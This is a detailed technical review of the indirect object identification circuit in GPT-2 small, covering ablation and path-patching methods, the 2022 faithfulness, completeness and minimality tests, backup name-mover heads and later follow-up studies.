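# The Incompleteness of the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in GPT-2 Small

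## The task and the circuit described in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internal components. One of its standard examples concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words to later ones, and proposed a role for each. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model from input to output. Nearly all of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

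The 2022 team called the behaviour indirect object identification, or IOI, and called the set of heads a circuit, meaning a subgraph of the model's computation that they claimed carries out the behaviour. Researchers have since called this circuit incomplete in quite different senses. It may be missing heads or connections between heads. Its score may depend on how it is measured, and other subgraphs may score equally well. The prompts may be too narrow, and the same heads may also do other work. Most of these criticisms stem from the team's choices about prompts, how to switch components off, or which parts of the model to leave alone.

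### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, a width of 768 and 124 million parameters. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) repeats these figures and still draws most of its candidate heads from the 2022 list. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

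Each position carries a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It begins as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its place in the text. Every layer then adds to it:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $i$, and $m_i$ is the output of the layer's MLP, the feed-forward block that follows the heads. Since every component adds to the same stream, a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 even if no component in between uses its output. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream with layer norm and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to produce the logits.

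An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head moves information from, and the values determine what information it moves. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight, and it "writes" its output into the stream. One head can influence a later head through the later head's queries, keys or values, and the 2022 analysis tests these routes separately.

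An MLP transforms the residual stream at each position separately and cannot bring in information from other tokens. Heads are labeled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### The prompts and the score

In the example sentence, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject. The subject occurs twice, at positions labeled S1 and S2. The last token, "to", is labeled END and is where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful but has a simple solution that a person can state.

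They generated prompts from 15 templates, such as "Friends [B] and [A] found a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE]", followed by a sentence in which B gives it to A. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every inserted word is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position. Each template exists in two orders, ABBA ("Mary and John ... John ... Mary") and BABA ("John and Mary ... John ... Mary"). If every prompt used the ABBA order, a model could succeed by always copying the first name. The published circuit covers both orders together. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) largely confirms the head-level account but reports subtle differences between the mechanisms for the two orders.

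Nothing in these templates requires grammar. The correct answer is always the name that occurs once, and a procedure that only counts names would get every prompt right. (The authors used this to construct prompts on which the model errs more often.)

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities:

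$$\text{logit}(\text{IO}) - \text{logit}(\text{S}) = \log \frac{p(\text{IO})}{p(\text{S})}$$

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the indirect object over the subject. It ranks the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of cases and gives it a mean probability of 49%.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the usual reason for preferring the logit difference to accuracy, which is that it is more sensitive and detects components that contribute consistently without deciding the outcome alone. With accuracy at 99.3%, removing a helpful head might not change any answers. However, the logit difference does not register a component that raises the logits of both names equally, for instance by making any name more likely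 after "gave a drink to". The circuit is therefore an account of how the model picks Mary over John, not of why it expects a name there.

### Switching components off

To learn whether a head matters, researchers ablate it ("knock out" in the 2022 paper). They replace its output with a value meant to carry no information about the task, then see how the model's answer changes. The result depends a good deal on the value they choose.

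Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. But zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which inserts the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on one other prompt. Neither mean nor resample ablation deletes everything a component carries, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Both remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts.

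Mean ablation and resample ablation also differ from each other, even when one averages the results of resample ablation over many prompts. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation inserts an average activation, while repeated resampling averages the effects of many different activations. These would be equivalent in a linear network, but GPT-2 is not linear, and an average of many activations may be a vector that the model never produces on a real prompt.

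What an ablation removes therefore depends on the reference prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* used the ABC distribution, which fills the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these prompts, and none is the obvious answer.

If a head's output at the second "John" signals that the name has occurred before, averaging that output over ordinary IOI prompts would remove the name's identity, which varies between prompts. The average would still contain the signal that the name is a repeat, because this is true of every IOI prompt, and the rest of the model could still use it. Averaging over ABC prompts removes this signal too, but keeps the grammatical information because the ABC sentences have the same structure. To preserve that information, the team computed a separate average for each template,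 since a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a conjunction in another, and averaging across templates would mix the two.

An ablated head in these experiments therefore still contributes the output typical of a sentence with the same structure but three different names.

Different changes to an IOI prompt expose different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping the positions of the two names while keeping their roles exposes components that track the value of the indirect object rather than its position. Replacing only the repeated name with a new one exposes components that respond to repetition. Changing all the names, as the ABC prompts do, is the broadest option, and Heimersheim and Nanda list it as the way to find and confirm all relevant components.

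To test the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues kept 26 heads, each only at the positions where it has a role (about 1.1% of all head-position pairs), and mean-ablated every other head output. The circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference but failed the hardest version of a stricter test, completeness.

### Path patching

Ablating a head shows that it matters, but not whether it acts directly on the output or through later heads. If head A feeds head B and B raises the logit of "Mary", then ablating A lowers the logit difference, just as it would if A raised that logit directly. The 2022 team devised path patching to distinguish these cases. It measures the effect of one sender head on one receiver, which can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. The procedure has five steps.

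1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on its ABC counterpart, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Prepare another run on the IOI prompt. Hold all heads at their stored IOI outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the ABC run.
3. Carry out this run while letting the MLPs and layer norms recompute. The change at the sender can now travel along the residual stream and through MLPs, but it cannot pass through another head, because all the others stay fixed.
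4. Record the value that the receiver would take under these conditions.
5. Run the model on the IOI prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

A large drop means that the path from sender to receiver carries information needed for the task. Each measurement is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

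A "direct" path here is one that passes through no other attention heads, though it may pass through any number of MLPs. An arrow between two heads in the published diagram can therefore include MLP computation that the diagram doesn't show.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), also from Redwood Research, later generalised path patching from testing one sender at a time to testing hypotheses about any set of paths from input to output. The paper defines a behaviour partly by its dataset, because an explanation that is accurate on one distribution of text may not hold on another.

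### Following the sentence through the heads

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this procedure:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The 2022 paper sorts the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven classes. In the example sentence, S1 is the first "John", S1+1 is "went", and S2 is the second "John".

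| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Marks "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Provides the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
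| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Names, in varying ways | Copies names once the name movers are gone |

The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* reports 28 heads in seven classes, but the full paper reports 26, which matches the number of heads in its table.

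The team worked backwards from the logits to find the circuit. Information flows towards the logits, and the sentence is easier to follow in that direction.

Two groups of heads detect that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first one. The induction heads get the same information indirectly. Earlier research had described how induction heads continue patterns: after the sequence A B ... A, they raise the logit of B. They rely on a previous token head, which stores at B the information that A came just before. In the example, heads 2.2 and 4.11 record at "went" that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads find that record and attend to "went". In ordinary text this would help predict "went", but here later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* did not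 investigate how they do this.

As a check, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, so the text had no meaning and no names. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier occurrence itself. These six heads therefore plausibly perform their labelled functions outside IOI too. The evidence for the other three, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, is weaker. The team found them only by tracing influences on the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Their attention is spread over several tokens, and the team calls them "fuzzy". On the random text 0.10 showed no sign of detecting duplicates, though on web text it does attend to earlier occurrences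 of repeated names.

The S-inhibition heads attend from END mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51 across the four heads. Their output at END changes the name movers' queries. When the team used path patching to replace this input to the name movers with its ABC counterpart, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

What do these heads write? The authors distinguish a token signal, roughly "avoid John", from a position signal, roughly "avoid the place where the repeated name first stood". To separate the two, they took the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from altered prompts and inserted them into the run on the original prompt. Swapping the first two names in the altered prompt, for example, keeps John as the repeated name but moves his first occurrence, so the token signal is right and the position signal wrong. Replacing both names with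 random ones keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. The resulting logit differences were:

| Token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal is enough to make the model prefer John. Inverting the token signal halves the logit difference, but the model still prefers Mary. Wang and colleagues approximate the logit differences in the table as $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where $S_{pos}$ is 1 or −1 and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. The formula somewhat underestimates all six values, so it seems to be missing a small constant, but the position signal clearly has the larger effect.

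The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When the team replaced the outputs of those heads with outputs from prompts with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, presumably from the token at S2, which they attend to.

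*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) does not pin down exactly what "position" means here. Its authors expected it to be the distance between the two occurrences of the name, and they showed that a longer opening, which moves both occurrences equally, leaves the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which broke attention layer outputs down into more interpretable directions, later arrived at a cruder cue, namely whether the repeated name comes after the word "and". That fits the induction route rather well. The token after the first "John" is "and" in "John and Mary" but "went" in "Mary and John went", so a head that attends to that token receives different information in the two orders. A longer opening would not change this cue either.

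Later experiments support the S-inhibition class in particular. *Same behavior, different mechanism* looks for the smallest set of heads whose last-token activations are enough to carry the behaviour when transferred between prompts. For GPT-2 small, at a threshold of 0.9, that set is three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, so the effect depends on several heads together, and testing them one at a time would understate it.

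**Copying the name.** With the first "John" suppressed, the name movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy her name to the output. The paper's most direct evidence is for this class. Patching the path from each head to the logits caused large drops in the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Over 500 samples, these heads' attention to a name correlated at more than 0.81 with how strongly they wrote in that name's direction.

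Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, applied each head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that token, and converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of samples in which the original name was among the top five logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

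In the published account, the name movers' queries contain only information about what to avoid. Makelov and colleagues found that the queries of head 10.0 represent the subject and the name order, as expected, but also the identity of the indirect object. The three-step procedure does not require this information at this point, because the name mover itself is supposed to find the remaining name.

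Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. Like the name movers, these negative name movers attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. Their copy score, computed with the sign reversed, is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. *Interpretability in the Wild* speculates that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

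The backup name movers are the most loosely defined class. They contribute little in the intact model but take over when the three name movers are knocked out. The team kept eight heads that each had an effect above 2% after the knockout and belonged to no other class, a rule it describes as arbitrary. Only four of them behave like name movers. Of the other four, heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, 11.2 favours the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

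A separate search recovered part of the list. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched one head at a time and kept those whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When it replaced names in the prompt and measured the logit difference, it flagged 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helpful and 10.7 and 11.10 as harmful. All seven are in the circuit. Name movers 9.6 and 10.0 fell below the threshold, as did every duplicate token, previous token and backup head. The search therefore supports including the heads with the largest individual effects, but doesn't show whether most of the others belong in the circuit.

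### What the authors left out

The circuit's largest omission is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, which the task requires. Whenever they ran the circuit, they kept only 26 of the model's 144 heads but left all 12 MLPs, the layer norms and the embeddings computing as usual.

The team found that knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any other single MLP did little harm. But knocking out all of the MLPs after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred John.

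The first MLP's effect is unsurprising, because it processes tokens with almost no context and researchers tend to regard it as an extension of the embedding. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer measurement on versions of the model trained further on IOI prompts, including deliberately corrupted ones, and again found no significant contribution from any single MLP after the first. If several of the eleven later MLPs do overlapping work, removing one at a time will show nothing, so the joint knockout is the more informative test, although it also disrupts much besides IOI. Still, a model that had simply lost track of the names should show almost no preference between them. A steady preference for John looks more like name copying that continues after the inhibition has failed, although the paper does not test this reading.

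The other gaps are smaller, and the paper lists most of them. It does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". For lack of time, it also omits the weight-level checks that would show how a duplicate token head recognises a match, or whether it copies position information. An initial analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, also found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of them attend to the two names, so the account does not transfer unchanged.

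Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* lists further open problems from Variengien and Conmy, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. Variengien's include how the position signal is encoded, what the duplicate token heads do outside IOI, and what role the MLPs play, which he rated "quite broad and hard". Conmy's suggestions also concern the MLPs. The Stanford Mistral models, which share GPT-2's design, all seemed to him to do IOI in the same way, but GPT-Neo, which is the same size, uses a composition of MLPs.

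## The completeness test that the circuit failed in its own paper

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, which they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The 87% reported above is the faithfulness result. To calculate it, they needed a score for any set of heads C. They run the model on an IOI prompt X, mean-ablate every head output outside C, and record the logit difference $f(C(X);X)$. The score is the average over IOI prompts:

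$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[f(C(X);X)\right]$$

The full model M scores 3.56. Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, so a smaller value is better. The gap for the 26 heads was 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56. The circuit therefore keeps 87% of the full model's score, a logit difference of about 3.10, though other ways of ablating give different figures. This logit difference corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1 for Mary over John, compared with 35 to 1 in the full model.

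The 26 heads and all the MLPs are enough to produce most of the behaviour, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses only these heads. The team had already run into this problem with the backup name movers.

### How a faithful circuit can omit half the mechanism

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that contains two identical, separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Both feed an OR operation, so the model succeeds if either one works. A researcher who found only $C_1$ would measure perfect faithfulness, because $C_1$ alone does everything the model does, but the explanation would leave out half of the mechanism.

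The omission becomes visible when the researcher removes $C_1$ from both sides of the comparison. The proposed circuit is now empty and fails, but the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds. The 2022 paper turns this into a general test. For any set K of heads inside the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without K and $M \setminus K$ is the model without K. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible K. When K is empty, the score is just the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful.

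Suppose that the imaginary model has a logit difference of 3 when at least one of its circuits works and 0 when neither does. The scores are then:

| Proposed circuit C | Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This kind of redundancy is a realistic worry for GPT-2 small, where every class in the circuit has at least two heads. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, but two heads that do different jobs across the training text may still do the same job on a set of prompts as narrow as IOI.

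The usual search methods also tend to miss such pairs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incompleteness largely to OR relations between components. Path patching replaces the output of one head at a time, so if either of two heads is enough, replacing one changes nothing and the search misses both. Denoising, which starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one activation at a time, detects either head of an OR pair but misses heads that only work together. On IOI, Chen and colleagues found that OR relations almost always join heads with the same function in the 2022 account, while AND relations typically join heads with different functions. One would expect this if heads with the same function can partly replace each other.

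### Looking for a set that breaks the circuit

A full completeness test would try every K. Even counting each of the 26 heads as a single unit, there are $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled K in three ways.

- They drew subsets of the circuit uniformly at random.
- They removed whole classes, such as all the name movers.
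- They ran a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

According to the paper, random subsets and whole classes all gave small scores, and the team took this as a sign that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The faithfulness result is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.) A gap this large would arise if, for example, the circuit lost its preference for Mary altogether while the full model kept nearly all of its own.

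The random subsets may have been an easier test than they seem. A uniformly random subset of the circuit's 26 heads contains 13 on average, and removing half of the circuit could well ruin the task for both the circuit and the model, which would give a small score even if the circuit were incomplete. The greedy search found smaller sets.

The search starts with an empty K. At each step it draws ten random heads from those left in the circuit, tries removing each one, and adds the one with the largest effect to K. The team ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from intermediate steps. According to the main text, the search maximises incompleteness, but the algorithm in the appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. If a head matters equally to the circuit and the full model, removing it does not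 increase incompleteness. So if the team ran the algorithm as printed, a search aimed directly at incompleteness might find sets with even higher scores. Either way, 3.09 is only a lower bound on the maximum incompleteness score.

The appendix lists four of the sets:

| Heads in K | Classes they come from |
|---|---|
| 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6, 9.9 | Previous token, induction, name mover |
| 4.11, 5.8, 8.6, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | Previous token, induction, S-inhibition, name mover, negative name mover |
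| 2.2, 4.11, 5.5, 10.7 | Previous token, induction, negative name mover |
| 2.2, 3.0, 5.8, 9.9, 10.7, 11.2, 11.10 | Previous token, duplicate token, induction, name mover, negative name mover, backup name mover |

Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets and left them to future work. The sets in the table are hard to interpret because they damage several stages at once without fully removing most of them, so the missing component could belong to any stage. If removing all the name movers hurt the circuit more than the model, by contrast, the model would have to contain something else that copies names. All four sets include at least one previous token head and one induction head, so perhaps GPT-2 small has another way, missing from the circuit, to detect the repeated name. Four sets are too few to establish this, though, especially if the search favoured heads with large effects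 on the circuit.

### Minimality

A circuit could pass the completeness test simply by including too much, and the whole model passes trivially. The minimality criterion guards against this. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other circuit heads such that removing v makes a clear difference once K is gone:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

This is the formula under the paper's chart of the results. The formula in the main text compares $F(C \setminus \{v\})$ with $F(C \setminus K)$, which must be a mistake, because it fails on the paper's own example. When the circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, v is a part of $C_1$, and K is $C_2$, removing v leaves $C_2$ intact and removing K leaves $C_1$ intact. The formula in the text therefore gives 3 − 3 = 0, as if v were useless. The formula under the chart compares $C_1$ without v, which scores 0,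 with $C_1$, which scores 3, so it correctly shows that v is needed.

The team chose K separately for each head. Some of the results are:

| Head v | K | F(C∖K) | F(C∖(K∪{v})) | Score | Share of F(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 22% |
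| 0.1 (duplicate token) | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 37% |
| 5.9 (induction) | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | 0.74 | 21% |
| 11.9 (backup name mover) | All other name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1% |

For head 9.9, K is empty. Removing this head alone lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, a score of 0.36. For head 8.10, K is the three other S-inhibition heads. Removing them leaves a logit difference of 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24, a score of 0.77.

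Every head in the circuit scored at least 1% of the original logit difference, and Wang and colleagues concluded that they had not included irrelevant heads. That threshold is low, and they did not measure what a head outside the circuit would score, a gap that later statistical tests address. The formula also takes an absolute value, so the score doesn't show the direction of the effect. Head 9.6 is supposed to raise the logit of "Mary", but once 9.9 and 10.0 are gone, removing it *increases* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. It still passes the test, even though its effect is the opposite of its stated role.

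The baseline is also inconsistent with the faithfulness result. When K is empty, $F(C \setminus K)$ is F(C), which should be about 3.10. The table lists 2.62, or 74% of the full model's score, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The team may have used a different sample of prompts or a different version of the circuit.

With all three name movers removed, the circuit's logit difference is 2.11 in the same table. Elsewhere the paper reports that knocking out these heads lowers the full model's logit difference by only 5%, which would leave about 3.4. Together these figures imply an incompleteness score of about 1.3 for the name mover class, which is hard to call small. Unless the two numbers come from different set-ups, the circuit did worse on this test than the paper suggests.

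### The naive circuit

As a baseline, the team built a smaller circuit from the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and leaves out all the backup and negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues give this naive circuit a faithfulness score of 0.1 and call it comparable to the full circuit, but the units are unclear. On either reading of the score, the smaller circuit is at least as faithful as the full one, which is off by 13%. The naive circuit is off by 3% if 0.1 is a gap in logit difference, like the full circuit's 0.46, and by 10% if 0.1 is a fraction of F(M).

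One likely reason is that the circuit's omissions cancel out. In the minimality table, removing both negative name movers raises the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. Without these heads the logit difference is too high, and leaving out helpful heads lowers it towards the target. Faithfulness only measures the distance between two averages, so it cannot detect errors that offset each other.

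The naive circuit failed the easier completeness tests. With random subsets or whole classes removed, the full model scored much higher than the naive circuit. As in the OR example, the naive circuit has nothing left that copies names once its name movers are removed, while the model still has its backups. The random subsets therefore had some value as a test, since removing them did distinguish the two circuits, whereas the greedy search found similarly high incompleteness scores for both.

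Wang and colleagues conclude that the criteria support their explanation but also point to gaps in it. The comparison with the naive circuit supports the positive part of that conclusion, since adding 13 heads made the circuit respond to the removal of heads much more as the model does, although it did not improve faithfulness. The greedy search results are harder to reconcile with the word "complete", because a single bad set K is enough to violate the criterion.

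The circuit and the full model undergo the same removal of half a dozen heads from several stages. They differ only in whether the head outputs outside the circuit are computed normally or held at their ABC averages, so the gap of 3.09 must come from outputs that the circuit leaves out. The removal puts the network in a state that it never enters on real text, which gives some reason to doubt the test, but the team found the backup name movers by the same kind of intervention. It remains unclear how much the omitted outputs contribute when the model is intact.

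### What became of the criteria

Researchers still cite the 2022 criteria, but many have replaced the search over K with something simpler. Chen and colleagues argue that a small sample of subsets gives an unreliable estimate, so they remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how much performance falls. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) runs the same test under the name "necessity (completeness)", keeping only the parts outside the circuit and checking that accuracy is close to zero. It also reduces minimality to the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains, which measures size but doesn't test whether each part is needed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a similar measure called "kill", which compares the effect of patching the circuit with the effect of patching every component under study. It does this because other components may compensate when the circuit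 is gone, which is also the reasoning behind the OR example.

Removing the whole circuit tests only one K, the case where K equals C. This exposes the omission in the OR example, but not in a slightly more realistic case. Suppose a model needs component S and either A or B, and its logit difference is 3 when it has them and 0 otherwise. The proposed circuit {S, A} is perfectly faithful. Removing it leaves only B, which is useless without S, so the logit difference falls to 0 and the circuit passes. But if K is A alone, removing A from both leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0 and the model, which still has S and B, with 3.

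The naive circuit has a similar structure, with the S-inhibition heads as S, the name movers as A and the backup name movers as B. The backups presumably also depend on the S-inhibition heads, so the naive circuit would probably pass the newer test, although it failed the 2022 version.

Results in *Query Circuits* (2025) suggest that the newer test is easy to pass. The paper describes scoring both a circuit and its complement (everything outside it) as standard practice. Circuits found by several different methods varied in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour, but their complements all scored similarly low. A low score for the complement may therefore mean only that the removed circuit contained something essential.

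Chen and colleagues showed that the newer measure can distinguish between search methods on GPT-2 small. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by combining both directions of patching did more damage than removing one found by the usual direction alone. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 runs with different random seeds, which makes sense if the usual method keeps an arbitrary member of each OR pair. However, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and the team concedes that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing methods.

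*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* stays closer to the original test. After further training on IOI prompts, the model's logit difference rose to between 6.32 and 26.83, depending on the length of training, and the circuits that the team found with the 2022 procedure reproduced at least 98% of it. But the team tested completeness only by removing whole classes of heads, a test that the original circuit also passed, according to its own paper. The team did not run a greedy search, so it is unclear whether these circuits would fail in the same way despite their near-perfect faithfulness.

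In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied all three criteria to a much larger mechanism. They studied how three models, each with three to four billion parameters, learn labels from examples in a prompt. A typical prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label.

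The circuit they describe resembles a lookup table. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. A signal that some label has appeared more than once helps switch the lookup on. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, much as the negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary".

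For the faithfulness test, Gao and Gao first kept 67 named heads in one of the models, Qwen3-4B, and replaced the output of every other head only at the last token. The 2022 team ablated heads at every position. The newer test therefore covers how the model reads the stored labels, and relies on the model having stored them correctly.

The result depended heavily on the replacement values. When these were averages over ordinary text, neither the named heads nor a random set of the same size preserved any of the model's preference for the correct label, so the test could not distinguish them. The test did distinguish them when the averages came from closely matched prompts, as in the 2022 paper, but those prompts had to use the same pair of labels. An early version that mixed label pairs shifted some results by up to one unit of log-probability.

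Gao and Gao report that the circuit keeps about 60% of the model's preference after they add twelve more heads. Under resample ablation, it kept 0.27 of the model's 0.55 for one type of label and 0.67 of 1.14 for another. A later version with 189 heads exceeded the full model by 0.89 and 1.26, and they call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. This would be a poor result by the 2022 definition, which measures faithfulness as the distance from the model in either direction, because an excess of 0.89 is larger than the model's original 0.55. They attribute the excess to the absence of the remaining heads, which on balance reduce the preference. If so, the 189 heads leave out part of what determines the model's answer.

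Their other completeness check tested whether heads chosen on one set of prompts have the same effect on new ones. Removing twenty readers lowered the preference for the correct label by 0.74 on new prompts, while removing twenty random heads had almost no effect. This check guards against choosing heads by chance, but it doesn't remove the same set K from both the circuit and the model.

No single head was necessary. The largest loss from removing one head in Qwen3-4B was 0.14. Gao and Gao argue that this is unavoidable because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so a preference of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. They acknowledge that the 2022 criterion is easier to meet, because a head may count as necessary after other heads have been removed. They did not run that version of the test, so it is unknown how many of the 189 heads would pass it.

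## Backup heads and self-repair

Some heads contribute to the answer whenever the model runs, while backup heads contribute little until a researcher removes another component. The formal completeness criterion requires a circuit to include both kinds, because the circuit and the model must behave alike after every removal. But Wang and colleagues also describe a complete circuit less formally, as one that contains all the nodes the model uses to perform the task, and it isn't obvious that GPT-2 small "uses" a backup head on an ordinary prompt. The better definition depends on the circuit's purpose. A circuit meant to explain how the model completes a normal sentence could leave out backup heads, but one meant to predict the effects of interventions needs them.

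### The discovery of the backup heads

The circuit had several heads of each kind, so the 2022 team suspected that they might have missed some. To check, they knocked out all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Path patching had suggested that the heads that write "Mary" are important, but that figure, taken as a measure of importance, would make them nearly irrelevant. The results differ because an ordinary knockout lets later heads respond to the change, while path patching prevents them from responding.

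The team then knocked out the name movers and repeated path patching from each head to the logits. Heads that had raised the logit difference only slightly in the intact model now contributed the most to it. The team chose the eight backup name movers from these heads. Some S-inhibition heads also passed the team's 2% threshold, so the backup class doesn't include every head that helps after the knockout.

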